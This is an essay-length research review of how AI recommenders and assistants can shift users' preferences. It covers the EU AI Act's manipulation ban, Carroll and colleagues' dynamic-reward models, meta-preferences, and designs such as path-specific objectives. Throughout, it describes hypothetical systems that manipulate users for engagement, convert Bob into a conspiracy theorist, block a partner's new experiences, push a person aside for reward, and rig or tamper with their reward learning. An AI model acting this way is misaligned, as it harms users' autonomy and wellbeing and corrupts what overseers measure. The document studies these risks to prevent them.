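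Harm is probably the greater obstacle. The guidelines recognise physical, psychological and financial or economic harm. Regulators should consider how severe the harm is, how many people it affects, how vulnerable they are, whether it accumulates, how long it lasts and whether it is reversible. Several of these factors support counting a slow preference shift as harm, because it can build up over years, reach millions of people and be hard to undo. But the effect on each individual must also be significant. The small shift in feelings towards the other party that Piccardi and colleagues measured might matter to a country without significantly harming any one reader.

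A change in someone's political opinions is not obviously a physical, psychological or financial harm. Franklin, Ashton and colleagues (2022), in *Missing Mechanisms of Manipulation in the EU AI Act*, argued for a wider idea of harm that would include lost time and damage to a person's right to form opinions without manipulation. *Manipulation and the AI Act* similarly gives years of mindless scrolling as an example of serious cumulative harm. A regulator could perhaps treat compulsive scrolling as psychological harm under the existing guidelines, but would find it harder to treat a reader's increased partisanship that way if the reader is content with it.

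Manipulation would be hard to prove because a regulator would have to show that a person made a decision she would not otherwise have made, and nobody can observe what she would have done with a different feed. EU consumer law requires only that a practice be likely to influence an average consumer. The AI Act takes a similar approach to distortion, according to the Future of Privacy Forum. But according to the commentary, the average consumer is a poor standard when a system adapts its messages to each person. A chatbot that manipulated only a few susceptible users would look harmless if judged by its effect on the average user.

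#### How the law treats the five cases

The jazz feed is almost certainly legal. The guidelines give the example of a music service that detects listeners' moods and recommends songs to match, while avoiding too much depressing music. They allow this because it does no significant harm. The Act does not cover the tutor because she is a person, and the ban would not apply to an AI tutor that did the same, because it would do no such harm.

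The therapy chatbot is open about its methods and helps the patient, so it should be legal too. The June 2023 draft exempted approved therapeutic systems if the patient gave specific informed consent. Europe barely regulated digital therapies at the time, and Franklin and colleagues warned that companies might abuse the exemption by writing a therapeutic purpose into their terms of service. Another part of Article 5 bans AI systems that exploit people's age, disability or social and economic situation. The guidelines' example is a therapy chatbot that takes advantage of people with cognitive disabilities to sell them expensive medical products.

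It is unclear whether the outrage feed counts as manipulation. If its stories are accurate and the service explains how it selects them, the feed may count as lawful persuasion, because the guidelines allow transparent appeals to emotion. If the service hides how it selects stories and exploits readers' biases, a regulator would still have to prove significant harm.

The booking assistant meets the first three conditions because it uses a deceptive technique and causes a decision that the user would not otherwise have made. Whether it meets the fourth depends on the trip. Missing urgent medical treatment could be significant harm, but missing a weekend in New York probably isn't. The clearest manipulation of the five may therefore usually be legal under Article 5(1)(a).

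Other European laws may apply where this ban does not. The Digital Services Act forbids online platforms from designing or operating their interfaces in a way that deceives or manipulates users, even if it causes no significant harm. But this rule covers only interfaces, and whether the order of posts in a feed is part of the interface is debatable.

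## Which preferences count when the system can change them

A ban on manipulation rules out some ways of changing people, but designers still have to decide what a system should aim for when even honest help will change its user. Carroll and colleagues introduce this problem with the example of Alice, who has health problems and asks her AI assistant to refuse any future requests for unhealthy food. Later, she tells it to disregard that instruction and order her fast food.

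If Alice is only tired and hungry, most people would want the assistant to at least remind her of her earlier request. If she has thought it over and decided she would rather enjoy her meals, refusing her seems disrespectful. The assistant may be unable to tell which is true.

Deciding which of Alice's preferences count gets harder if the assistant has influenced her. Suppose its developers trained it to maximise her future satisfaction, and it learned that soothing her worries about her health satisfied her more than urging her to eat well. It ignores her original request, and she ends up eating badly and feeling fine about it. She now approves of what the assistant did, though she might have called it manipulation beforehand.

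### A model in which the judge can change

An ordinary MDP has one reward function, which scores every step by the same standard. Carroll and colleagues replace it with a *dynamic-reward MDP* (DR-MDP), in which the person's standard can change and the system can affect it. A DR-MDP consists of:

- a set of states and a set of actions, as before
- a set Θ of *cognitive states* that the person could be in
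- a reward function R_θ for each cognitive state θ
- a transition function T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a), which gives the probability of each next state s′ and next cognitive state θ′ after action a

Carroll and colleagues define a person's cognitive state broadly, to include anything that affects how she evaluates the system, such as her preferences, beliefs and mood. They do this because methods for learning what people want cannot separate a lasting value from a passing craving. They take R_θ to be whatever the best available method would infer from her at that moment.

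Each version of the person can evaluate any action, including one the system takes after her preferences have changed. For example, Alice today has a view about what the assistant should do when she craves a burger next month. Adding θ to the state of an ordinary MDP, with a single reward that depends on it, would give each step only one score, most naturally the one she would give at the time. Using that model would mean choosing between the preferences of the two Alices without making the choice explicit.

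A policy is optimal with respect to θ if it earns the highest expected total reward when R_θ scores every step. A DR-MDP is *normatively ambiguous* if no policy is optimal with respect to every cognitive state the person could reach. Alice's case is ambiguous if in one cognitive state she wants the assistant always to refuse to order fast food, and in the other she wants the assistant always to order it.

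To say what counts as influence, the model needs a baseline. Carroll and colleagues use an *inaction policy*, under which the system does nothing. A policy π influences the person if

P(θ₀, θ₁, θ₂, … | π) ≠ P(θ₀, θ₁, θ₂, … | inaction)

that is, if her cognitive states are likely to develop differently from how they would have developed without the system. An assistant can do nothing by staying silent, but a feed has to show something. Researchers have used newest-first feeds, random recommendations and no platform at all as baselines, and the same feed may count as influencing its readers on one baseline and not on another.

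### Eight objectives

When a person can change, the designer of a system that serves them has to choose which version of the person should supply the scores it adds up. Carroll and colleagues compare eight ways to make this choice. In the table, r(t, θ) is the score the person would give, in cognitive state θ, to what the system does at step t. The sums run over all steps up to the horizon, and the system maximises their expected value.

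| Objective | What the system maximises | Why it seems right | Similar existing method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | Σ r(t, θₜ), where θₜ is her state at step t | The person living through a moment should judge it | RL recommenders rewarded for clicks |
| Final reward | Σ r(t, θ_H), where θ_H is her state at the end | People judge best in hindsight | Tuning a chatbot on ratings of finished replies |
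| Initial reward | Σ r(t, θ₀), where θ₀ is her state at the start | If later changes to her standard don't count, the system should gain nothing by causing them | Learning what a user wants once, then training on long simulated conversations |
| Natural-shift reward | Σ r(t, θ), averaged over the states θ she would be in at step t under inaction | She would have changed anyway | Recommenders judged by natural preference shifts |
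| Constrained real-time reward | Σ r(t, θₜ), using only policies that do not influence her | Her current judgement is safe to use if the system cannot alter it | None (a new proposal) |
| Myopic reward | r(t, θₜ) for the present step only | The system cannot exploit a future it ignores | Click predictors |
| Privileged reward | Σ r(t, θ*), where θ* is a state chosen by the designer | One state of mind is the right one to judge from | Methods that correct for users' biases |
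| Unambiguous desirability | No single sum. For every reachable θ, Σ r(t, θ) must be at least as high as under inaction | No version of her should lose because the system exists | None (a new proposal) |

The last objective, *ParetoUD* in full, also requires the system to pick a *Pareto efficient* policy from those that pass. This means that no other passing policy is better for one version of the person and at least as good for all the rest.

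Existing methods match these objectives only loosely. Ordinary chatbot tuning resembles final reward if each word counts as a step, because the rater judges the reply after reading all of it, but it resembles myopic reward if each whole reply counts as a step.

For each objective, Carroll and colleagues found a case where it fails, either because the best policy under that objective influences someone in a way that seems wrong or because that policy does almost nothing. Myopic reward fails in the cases already described, such as clickbait.

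A system that maximises real-time reward over a long enough horizon turns Bob into a conspiracy theorist. It can also choose actions that every version of a person opposes. In one example, a person in her original state scores inaction by the system at 5 and influence at 0. Influence puts her in a second state, where she scores inaction at 25 and influence at 20, and inaction returns her to the first. She prefers inaction in both states. Over three steps, inaction gives a total of 5 + 5 + 5 = 15, while influencing her twice and then stopping gives 0 + 20 + 25 = 45, because influence moves her into the state where she scores both actions higher and keeps her there.

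To argue that correct scores show she is better off in the second state, a defender of real-time reward has to assume that a point from one version of a person is worth the same as a point from another. But one version may score more generously than the other. The original Bob also can't protect himself by scoring his conversion at −10,000, because the converted Bob could raise his own scores in reply, and neither would have a reason to stop.

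Final reward gives the system even more freedom, because this objective ignores the scores of every earlier version of the person. The system converts Bob with a horizon of only one step. After the conversion, he scores being converted at +100, whereas he would have scored being left alone at +10.

### The poet who hates poetry

Optimising initial reward can lead a system to motivate people towards lives they will hate, even though it seems cautious to serve the wishes they had before the system could affect them. Carroll and colleagues give an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984). A man they call Derek wants above all to be a poet, even if it would not make him happy. He is not pursuing this ambition, but his AI assistant could motivate him to. If he becomes a poet, he will hate it.

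In their version, Derek scores each step of his life as a poet at −10 once he is living it. The other numbers here are illustrative. Suppose the assistant decides each month whether to push him to write. The ambitious Derek scores a month of writing at +10, and both he and the poet Derek score a month without writing at 0. Derek regains his ambition whenever he gives up writing.

Over ten months, pushing Derek every month earns 10 × 10 = 100 by his initial standard, and leaving him alone earns 0. An assistant that maximises initial reward will therefore push him every month. But if Derek scores each month by the preferences he has at the time, he is ambitious only in the first month, and each of the other nine scores −10. The total is then 10 − (9 × 10) = −80, and it keeps falling as long as the assistant keeps pushing.

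The assistant has changed what Derek wants, although it gains nothing from the change itself. Living the life he rated most highly would turn him against it. Some people will side with the ambitious Derek because they think good poems are worth a poet's unhappiness. Even if they are right, a system that serves people's initial preferences can still change those preferences.

Several other objectives fail in the same case. Natural-shift reward gives the same result as initial reward, because Derek would have kept his ambition without the assistant. Privileged reward does too, if the designer thinks the ambitious Derek is the right judge. Final reward instead favours pushing Derek for nine months and then letting him give up, so that the ambitious Derek is back in time to judge. This earns 90, while pushing him to the end would leave the unhappy poet as judge and earn −100.

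### Lock-in

Optimizing for people's initial reward can also stop them from changing when they should. Carroll and colleagues call this *reward lock-in*. They adapted the term from *value lock-in*, the worry that advanced AI could fix a whole society's values in place. Reward lock-in applies the idea to one person over the time they use a system.

If Bob is already a conspiracy theorist when a system learns what he wants, training it on either initial or myopic reward will keep him one. If he somehow loses interest, a system trained on initial reward will show him more conspiracy theories until he is converted again, because its reward is still based on the preferences he started with. Asking him again every few months may not help, since he will say he wants more of the same if he is still a conspiracy theorist. A therapy chatbot could do similar harm by encouraging unhealthy thoughts that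 a patient endorses at the first session but would otherwise have come to question.

A system can also lock in someone's preferences by keeping new experiences away from them. Carroll and colleagues describe a cooking game in which a robot helps a human player who at first enjoys only delivering finished dishes. In their model, doing a job makes the player enjoy it more, and carrying a single onion to the pot would make that job as appealing as delivering dishes. The player would then spend less time delivering dishes, which would lower the score as judged by the player's original preferences. The robot therefore has an incentive to block the player from ever picking up an onion, even when picking one up would help them both win. A feed that never showed a reader anything outside her present interests would have a similar effect.

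### Caution, and its price

Constrained real-time reward and unambiguous desirability avoid these failures, but mostly by making the system do nothing. In the cases of Bob and Derek, inaction is the only policy that satisfies either objective. That seems right for Bob, but people go to a tutor or a therapist to change, and a system that isn't allowed to influence them is of little use.

Unambiguous desirability permits influence that every version of a person would welcome. Carroll and colleagues give the example of Taylor, who cannot decide whether to become a cook or a teacher. Each future Taylor would prefer the career they ended up in, but both agree with the present Taylor that being stuck is worst. The system may therefore encourage either career. The rule doesn't determine which, although the choice will determine which preferences Taylor ends up with.

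The rule allows an action only if the person would approve of it in every cognitive state they could reach, including states that only a manipulative system would produce. If an assistant could talk Alice into despising vegetables, it could give her a diet plan only if she would still approve of the plan after that change. A more persuasive system can bring about more of these states, so the rule allows it to do less.

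Privileged reward instead relies on the designer to choose the right preferences to judge by. The best-known candidate is Eliezer Yudkowsky's *coherent extrapolated volition* (2004), which is roughly what people would want if they knew more, thought faster and were more like the people they wish they were. Nobody has ever been in that state, so a system would have to infer these preferences from the choices of real people. Carroll and colleagues doubt that this is possible, because the same behaviour is consistent with many combinations of true preferences and mistakes.

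They conclude that designers must either add value only where the benefit is unambiguous, and risk doing very little, or make difficult judgements about which kinds of influence are acceptable. They are cautiously optimistic about the second option. People manage to help friends and children who are changing, usually in acceptable ways, without a theory of whose preferences count.

### The same numbers with a different story

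Carroll and colleagues argue that no formula using only the contents of the model can succeed where these eight fail.

Their argument uses the example of Diana, who is lying on the couch, tired and scrolling through bad news on her phone. Her AI personal trainer can nudge her to work out or leave her alone. While tired, she scores a nudge at −100 and being left alone at +10. A nudge makes her energetic, and she then scores nudges at +100 and being left alone at −100. While energetic, she even wants the trainer to nudge her on days when she is tired, although she knows she won't want it then.

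Diana's case has the same actions, transitions and scores as Bob's, and differs only in the story. Yet many people who think it wrong to convert Bob think it at least acceptable to nudge Diana. If they are right about both, any rule based only on the mathematics will get one case wrong, because it must treat the two alike.

One could object that the model leaves out what makes the cases different. Perhaps the trainer is honest and the conspiracy theories are false, or exercise is good for Diana by a standard she already accepts. Carroll and colleagues partly agree, but they doubt that designers could ever include everything relevant in the model. The objection is good, but it supports their main point. If the cases differ in how the change came about, a system needs information about honesty, evidence and consent, which better measurements of what people like before and after the change will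 not provide.

The verdict on Diana is also open to doubt. She may have a good reason for wanting to be left alone, and a trainer that overrides that wish in favour of what she wants when she is energetic is being paternalistic.

*Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) raises a similar problem about real decisions. It examines people whose moral preferences about who should receive a donated kidney changed over time. If someone's answers change because she has stopped considering all the information, a system should probably ignore the change. If they change because she has worked out what she thinks, it should follow her new view. A developer who had only her answers could not tell why they had changed, even though no AI system had tried to influence her.

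### How philosophers have approached changing selves

Philosophers and economists debated changing preferences long before recommenders existed, and Carroll and colleagues draw on that work. Parfit argued in 1982 that a person might like to judge her life as a whole, from no particular time, but that she always has to judge it from some point within her life.

In *Sour Grapes* (1983), Jon Elster examined *adaptive preferences*, which people form unintentionally in response to what is available to them. The title comes from the fable of the fox who cannot reach some grapes and decides that they are sour. The fox's contentment without grapes is poor evidence that he is better off without them. Amartya Sen and Martha Nussbaum raised the same concern about people who have adjusted to deprivation. The concern also applies to a user whose feed has offered only short videos for years. She may honestly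 prefer them, and a satisfaction survey would not detect what she had stopped wanting.

L. A. Paul's *Transformative Experience* (2014) concerns choices that change the person who makes them, such as having a first child. Someone who has never been a parent can't know what it will be like for her, and becoming one may change what she cares about. She can't simply rely on her present preferences, which she may not keep, or on her future ones, which she doesn't yet know. Paul concludes that the usual standards of rational choice give her no basis for deciding. If Paul is right, an AI assistant would have no basis for advising her either, however much data it had about other parents, unless it could explain why their later preferences should count for her now.

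Richard Pettigrew is more hopeful. In *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2019), he proposes that a person should give a weight to each of her past, present and future selves and choose what has the highest weighted average value. Bob's numbers show how much then depends on the weights. If the converted Bob has weight w and the original Bob has weight 1 − w, a step of conspiracy theories is worth

100w − 100(1 − w) = 200w − 100

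and a step of inaction is worth

−100w + 10(1 − w) = 10 − 110w

The conspiracy theories win if w is above about 0.35. Pettigrew's method makes the disagreement precise, but someone still has to choose the weights. Carroll and colleagues add that a person who revises her weights as she changes may keep abandoning her own plans. An AI system that carried out the plan for her could keep to it, though by then she might object to that.

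Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, object to dividing a person into selves at all, because weighing the preferences of separate moments ignores whatever makes those moments parts of one life.

Cass Sunstein writes about influence by someone else, usually a government that "nudges" people towards better choices. In a 2019 paper, Paul and Sunstein hold that a nudge is legitimate if it makes people better off "as judged by themselves" afterwards. This test is circular when the nudge has changed the standard people judge by, even though it seems respectful to leave the verdict to them. The converted Bob is delighted with his conversion and the later Alice is happy with her burgers, so both changes would pass, as would any manipulation that succeeded in making people approve of its results.

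Pettigrew's 2022 remedy is to require approval both before and after the nudge. Unambiguous desirability extends this idea to long sequences of actions and to every self the person could become. Pettigrew's version is less strict because it uses what he calls *global* utilities, which take into account what the person values at other times as well as now. Tired Diana might therefore approve of being nudged, all things considered, while hating the idea at that moment. The original Bob would still object to his conversion. This rule can distinguish the two cases, but only by using Diana's opinion of her own reluctance, which her scores didn't include.

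### Asking people how they want to change

Such opinions are the meta-preferences that Ashton and Franklin would use to separate welcome changes from unwelcome ones. They distinguish four combinations:

| | She likes it | She dislikes it |
|---|---|---|
| She is glad that she does | Righteous pleasure | Righteous hatred |
| She wishes that she didn't | Guilty pleasure | Guilty hatred |

Alice may enjoy fast food but wish she didn't, and Diana may hate exercise but wish she didn't. A feed that learned only from clicks would treat a pleasure the user wishes she didn't have the same as one she approves of.

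Ashton and Franklin also distinguish a person's wish about what she will like in future from her wish about how that change happens. Someone might want to become more interested in politics, but through reading and argument rather than through a feed that makes her angry. A system could satisfy the first wish and violate the second. It could also do wrong by preventing a change, for example by continuing to serve a taste that a user wants to outgrow.

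Ashton and Franklin maintain that meta-preferences are more stable than ordinary preferences, which would give them a practical advantage. Walking past a fast-food restaurant can change what someone wants for lunch, but it seldom changes their wish to be healthy. Changing that wish may take something like a chronic illness.

Ashton and Franklin suggest that a recommender could learn users' meta-preferences by telling them what it has inferred about them and showing the evidence. It might tell a user that she seems to like musicals from the 1970s and list the ones she watched. If she says this doesn't reflect her tastes, the system can treat those choices as an anomaly. This would take little work to build and would catch some errors that more click data would only reinforce.

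Ashton and Franklin's other proposal, asking for consent before each change, would be harder to carry out. The system would have to predict how each item will affect each user, and the trials with real people suggest that such predictions would often be poor. Most single items have a tiny effect, so the user would get either many trivial warnings or one vague question about the whole feed. Her answers would also be stated preferences, which can depend on how the question is worded and can be misreported. Ashton and Franklin did not test either proposal on users.

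Alice's case shows another limit of relying on meta-preferences. Her first request was effectively a meta-preference, since it told the assistant how to treat her later wishes. Ulysses did the same when he had his sailors tie him to the mast so that he could hear the Sirens safely. The sailors were right to ignore his pleas because everyone knew that the song caused them. But Alice's second request might be a craving she foresaw, or it might be a new meta-preference that replaces the old one. The assistant still has to decide which of the two instructions has authority, now at the level of meta-preferences.

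If a recommender changed someone's meta-preferences, it could then change their lower-level preferences with their approval. Ashton and Franklin don't know how easy it would be to change meta-preferences. A feed full of articles about the joys of not worrying might make Alice stop wishing that she ate better, and she would then approve of what had been a guilty pleasure.

One could protect meta-preferences by appealing to preferences about them, but a system could change those too, and the same problem would recur at each level. The economist David George replied in 2001 that this regress seldom matters in practice. He argued that most changes affect what people want but not whether they approve of wanting it, so their approval can still serve as a standard. This is plausible for advertising, his main subject, but less clear for a chatbot that discusses a user's values with her every day,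 because such conversations can change both at once. Researchers could check by asking people in long trials what they want and whether they are glad to want it. The trial by Kirk and colleagues, which found that warm chatbots increased people's desire for AI companionship, would have been a good place to ask.

Meta-preferences are useful evidence, and they would settle many ordinary cases in which a user's wishes about herself are clear and predate the system's influence. DR-MDPs cannot yet represent them directly. Carroll and colleagues suggest extending the model so that people can score changes in their own cognitive state as well as the system's actions.

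### Whether to aim at preferences at all

The difficulty may come from treating preferences as the target. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues criticise what they call the *preferentist* approach to AI, which holds that a system serves someone well by satisfying her preferences as far as possible. They argue that people construct their preferences from values and reasons, often on the spot, and that these preferences vary with the context.

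They accept that a learned reward can work well for a narrow task. Someone buying groceries or planning a trip usually knows how to trade cost against quality, and the system affects little beyond the task. Problems arise with assistants that a person uses for years and across many parts of her life.

A common proposal is to serve *informed preferences*, meaning what the person would want if she knew more or had thought harder. This handles some kinds of change, such as when Alice wants fast food because she wrongly believes that her condition has cleared up. The assistant can then act on what she would want if she knew the truth. But preferences also change through drift, deliberate effort and transformative experiences. Someone who takes up an art form and comes to love it has not corrected a mistake, and her new preferences are no better informed than her old ones in any way that settles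 which should count.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose that an AI system should instead meet the standards that suit its social role, as a good doctor or librarian does. A general assistant would aim to be a good assistant, and the people affected by such systems would negotiate what that requires. Such a standard might require Alice's assistant to remind her of her earlier request, ask whether she has changed her mind, and accept her answer, without first working out whether her earlier or current preferences are the real ones. It might also forbid the assistant to soothe justified worries.

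This has a clear advantage over the eight objectives. A system can raise its score under real-time or final reward by changing the user, but making her easier to please does not alone make it a better assistant by a standard agreed elsewhere. The advantage depends on who assesses the system. If the company measures good assistance by users' ratings, the incentive to change users returns. People will also disagree about what a good assistant does, especially when someone wants help changing so much that her family would not recognise her. Over longer periods, widely used systems could shift the public norms that the standards come from.

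*Full-Stack Alignment* (2025) supports the criticism by arguing that a list of preferences ranks options without recording the person's reasons, so a system has nothing to reason with when two rankings conflict. Economists and philosophers have tried to improve such lists, for example by excluding choices made under addiction or by adding meta-preferences. According to the paper, each of these changes relies on a judgement about what is good or reasonable that comes from outside the theory of preferences. Bob and Diana illustrate this, since people tell them apart using ideas such as deception and health.

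In *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences*, Gârbacea (2026) takes nearly the opposite view, arguing that systems should learn each user's preferences and keep updating them. Developers usually average many people's judgements into one reward. If 60 percent of annotators like direct answers and 40 percent like careful qualifications, a chatbot trained on the average will be direct with everyone. Gârbacea acknowledges that personalisation brings risks of lock-in and manipulation, but considers them manageable if every personalised system must obey the same safety limits.

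That is persuasive for matters such as tone and level of detail, which make up most of Gârbacea's examples, but less so for the cases here. A safety limit could stop a chatbot from encouraging drug use, but Alice's comfortable bad diet and Bob's taste for conspiracies might fall within the limits. Gârbacea also says that a system which learns continuously must separate stable preferences from passing noise, but a preference that the system has locked in would also look stable.

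Two papers from July 2026 treat a system's influence on preferences as part of what alignment should address. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) argues that if people form preferences by interacting with a system, the system helps produce the signals it is trained to satisfy. It adds that people have preferences at several levels, and that it is unclear which level should have authority. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) objects both to systems that adopt one fixed set of values for everyone and to personal assistants that treat a user's current preferences as settled. It cites a proposal by Kanwal and Tran that alignment should mean "regulating how AI systems influence the evolution of human preferences". On this view, a developer would be responsible for how Alice came to change her mind as well as for whether she got her burger. The developer would still need a standard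 for acceptable influence, which preferences alone do not provide.

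## Designs meant to limit influence on users

Even without an agreed standard for good influence, designers can try to stop a system from gaining reward by influencing users. In Evans and Kasirzadeh's diagram, a recommendation changes the user's opinions, her opinions affect her clicks, and her clicks produce reward. A designer can intervene at several points on this path, for example by penalising the system for changing her, by leaving the effect of her changed opinions out of the reward, or by choosing content whose effects cancel out. Almost all these designs need information about the user that click logs do not contain.

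### Charging a recommender for preference shifts

In their 2022 paper on recommenders, Carroll and colleagues propose that before a company releases a new recommender, it estimate how the recommender would change users, then train it to avoid changes that the company has no reason to trust. This estimate is difficult because the company has data only from its older recommenders.

Their solution is a neural network that reads a user's history, meaning the lists of items she saw and the item she picked from each. The network outputs a guess about her next preferences. A fixed formula turns this guess into a prediction of what she will pick from the next list, in which the chance of picking an item is proportional to

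e^(β × value of the item to her)

where β sets how consistently she picks what she values most. Training adjusts the network until the predicted picks match the real ones, so nobody has to observe her preferences directly. The method does depend on the formula, although in a test with a somewhat wrong formula the predictions were about as good.

To forecast the effect of a new recommender, the researchers have it choose the next list, then sample the user's pick from the network's predicted probabilities. They add the list and the pick to the history and repeat. Many such runs show where users' preferences might end up.

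The forecast then needs something to compare it with. Ideally, Carroll and colleagues would use the preferences a person would develop if she could take in everything on offer and had full control over how she changed. Since no such person exists, they substitute a recommender that picks at random, and call the changes that occur under it *natural preference shifts*. Training maximises the expected total of

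r(uₜ) + ν₁r(u₀) + ν₂r(uₜ′)

Each term measures the value of the item the user picks at step t, using a different set of preferences. The first term uses her preferences at that step, uₜ. The second uses her initial preferences, u₀. The third uses uₜ′, the preferences she would have had by then if the recommendations had been random. The weights ν₁ and ν₂ set how much the second and third terms count, and in the experiment all three terms had equal weight. A recommender that shifted a jazz listener's taste to something else would score well on the first term and badly on the other two.

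The table gives the scores of four recommenders, which the researchers trained and tested on simulated users:

| Recommender | By preferences at the time | By initial preferences | By preferences under random recommendations | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Myopic, no penalty | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 | 9.69 |
| RL, no penalty | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 | 6.33 |
| Myopic, with penalty | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 | 12.90 |
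| RL, with penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 | 16.05 |

RL without a penalty earned the most engagement (first column) by shifting users' preferences into one small region. Adding the penalty kept their preferences much closer to where they started.

The combined score adds up the same three terms that the penalised systems were trained to maximise, so it is not an independent test, and penalised RL should win if training works at all. The loss of engagement is more informative. Penalised RL got 30 percent less engagement than unpenalised RL and 8 percent less than the plain myopic system. Carroll and colleagues describe the loss as slight, but engineers at large platforms publish papers about gains of a fraction of one percent, so a company would probably disagree.

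A company would not know its users' true preferences, so it would have to train its recommender using the learned network. Penalised RL trained this way still reached a combined score of 15.52. The network was less reliable at measuring harm. It scored unpenalised RL at 1.28 by users' initial preferences, when the true figure was −0.08, and at 2.05 by their natural preferences, when the true figure was −1.09. A company relying on these estimates could have identified the worse recommender but not measured the size of the difference accurately.

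The simulated users also made the problem easy to find. They all started with similar preferences, and Carroll and colleagues built in two ranges of preferences where users choose more consistently, so that moving users there would increase the system's reward. They say they chose a setting in which RL would act on its incentive to shift preferences. Real preferences depend on beliefs and events that the network would need far more data to capture.

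The penalty applies to any departure from the two reference points, including changes that a user would welcome. The cases of Derek and Bob show that neither reference point is always the right one. A large enough gain in engagement can also outweigh the penalty.

*Constructive Alignment* proposes a cap on how far a system may shift its users' preferences. The designer chooses a baseline policy and measures the distance between the preferences a user would have under it and under the real system. One limit applies to the shift in a single step and another to the cumulative shift. If the preferences can't be observed, the designer can compare the choices people would make in a fixed situation under each policy. The system may not exceed the cap even if doing so would increase engagement. But the cap measures only the size of a shift, not whether it is good for the user, so a good tutor might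 reach the limit while a small harmful shift is allowed.

### Leaving the user's opinions out of the calculation

Both the penalty and the cap require a designer to say how much change is too much. In *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022) try to avoid that question. They call part of a system's environment *delicate* if it is hard to say what a good value for it would be and if deliberately influencing it can easily do harm. Their main example is a person's political beliefs, since a designer may think it wrong to rank beliefs at all. They aim for a system that gains nothing from its effects on the delicate part.

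They illustrate this with a robot that wants to reach an ice cream before it melts. A person is blocking the short way, which runs beside a river. The robot has three possible actions:

| Action | If the person is on the path | If the person is in the river |
|---|---|---|
| Take the long way | Reward of 1, and the episode ends | Reward of 1, and the episode ends |
| Take the short way | Nothing happens | Reward of 10, and the episode ends |
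| Barge | The person falls into the river, with no reward | Nothing happens |

With ordinary RL, the robot learns to push the person into the river and then take the short route, for a total reward of 10. A designer could penalise pushing, but would first have to think of it and decide how bad it is.

A *path-specific objective* excludes any effect an action has on the reward through the delicate state, which here is the person's position. If the robot barges and then takes the short way, training calculates the reward as if the person had stayed on the path. The person would then block the short way, so the plan earns 0. The long way earns 1, so the robot takes it.

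If a crime story made a reader uneasy and she clicked more the next week as a result, a news feed trained this way would not be rewarded for the extra clicks. It would still be rewarded for later clicks with other causes, such as her returning for the second part of a series, whereas myopic training would reward neither kind.

The calculation needs a default for the delicate state, such as how the reader's mood would have developed under a feed the designer trusts. If the designer cannot simulate that, it may be enough to use a rule of thumb for how moods change or to hold the mood at its present value. The designer must also estimate what the reader would click next week after seeing the crime story but in the mood of someone who had not seen it. Those two conditions never occur together, and beyond a single step no experiment can measure the result. The designer has to simulate it or make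 further assumptions, and needs a causal model of the reader in either case.

### Not trying to change someone, and trying not to

The robot in the example does not protect the person on the path. If she slips and falls into the river, the robot takes the short way and collects its 10 points. Farquhar and colleagues also tested a robot that acts at random a tenth of the time. It sometimes barged by accident and then took advantage of the result. If the long way had involved knocking someone into the river, the objective would not have penalised that either.

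A system trained not to change people has the opposite fault, an incentive to prevent changes they would have made anyway. The robot that kept its partner from picking up an onion was preventing such a change. A feed with a path-specific objective has no such incentive. If a reader becomes interested in politics after an election, the feed can adapt to her new interest, but it had no incentive to create it.

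Indifference is safe only if the delicate state is also *stable*, meaning that behaviour not aimed at it rarely does harm. Farquhar and colleagues compare a stable state to a puzzle box, which opens easily for someone who knows where to press but stays shut for someone who fumbles with it. They suggest that political beliefs may be fairly stable because people are influenced from many directions, but they acknowledge that stability is hard to prove.

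They also tried the method on Krueger and colleagues' simulated news site, where readers' interests are not stable. They treated readers' interests as delicate, but not their loyalty, because they thought a feed may fairly earn loyalty through good service. Population-based training then ranked the copies of the recommender by how well they would have done if readers' interests had followed a default. All three kinds of default reduced the drift in interests without a meaningful loss of accuracy, and added less than 15 percent to training time.

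The drift continued, though, because any feed changes these readers. An accurate feed changed them faster than random articles did because it kept showing the same topics. Context swapping, the earlier remedy, ended with more drift, partly because it made the feed more accurate. An accurate feed would also change real readers faster than random articles if the articles they found most interesting also happened to radicalise them.

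### Scoring by an earlier model of the user

The simplest default is to base the reward on a user's original opinions. Everitt and colleagues suggest rewarding a feed for the clicks predicted by a model of those opinions, instead of the user's real clicks. *Incentives for Responsiveness, Instrumental Control and Impact* (2020) explains that content still influences the user's opinions, but those changes no longer affect the reward. The feed is still rewarded for showing articles that the user would have liked before her opinions changed.

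*Discovering Agents* (2022) points out that whether the method works depends on where the model comes from. Companies commonly fit such models to past clicks by people whom earlier recommendations had already influenced. If crime stories in the old records led to more clicks a week later, the model may predict more clicks next week whenever the feed shows a crime story today. The feed would then still learn to show crime stories, even though its reward included no clicks from current readers. Preventing this requires a model that predicts a reader's response to each article with her original opinions held fixed.

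This proposal resembles one of several remedies for reward tampering analysed in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019). Evans and Kasirzadeh think that most of those remedies do not apply to recommenders, because they assume *uninformativity*, which means that the hidden quantity a system might tamper with has no effect on the next state. In a feed, that quantity is the user's opinions, which do affect the record of clicks that RL needs.

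A fixed model of the user does not need this assumption, so Evans and Kasirzadeh treat it as the one remedy that might transfer. They doubt that anyone yet knows how to build it. The model must be detailed enough to replace real clicks and must also allow for changes the user makes on her own. If a reader becomes interested in politics and the model is out of date, the feed will keep showing her very little about it. But updating the model from her recent clicks would again let the feed affect its reward by influencing her.

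### Learning what people want without steering the answer

A system that keeps learning what a person wants can gain by steering what it learns. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a child who asks a parent which career to aim for and adopts the first answer. The child will score 10 as a successful banker but only 1 as a successful doctor, because banking is easier. A child who knows that the mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor" can get the easier goal by asking the mother.

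A learning process is *riggable* if the learner's own behaviour can change, on average, which reward it ends up with. Alice's assistant could rig its learning by asking about her diet only when she is hungry, because she would then give the answer that is easiest to satisfy.

Armstrong and colleagues built the example as a small grid with a parent on either side, money to the north and a stethoscope to the south. Each move reduced the reward by 0.1. When both parents would have said "doctor", a program trained by Q-learning learned not to ask. Its goal therefore stayed an even mixture of the two careers, and it went straight to the money. This scored 4.9 by the mixed goal. By the goal either parent would have given it, going to the money scored −0.1, while fetching the stethoscope would have scored 0.9.

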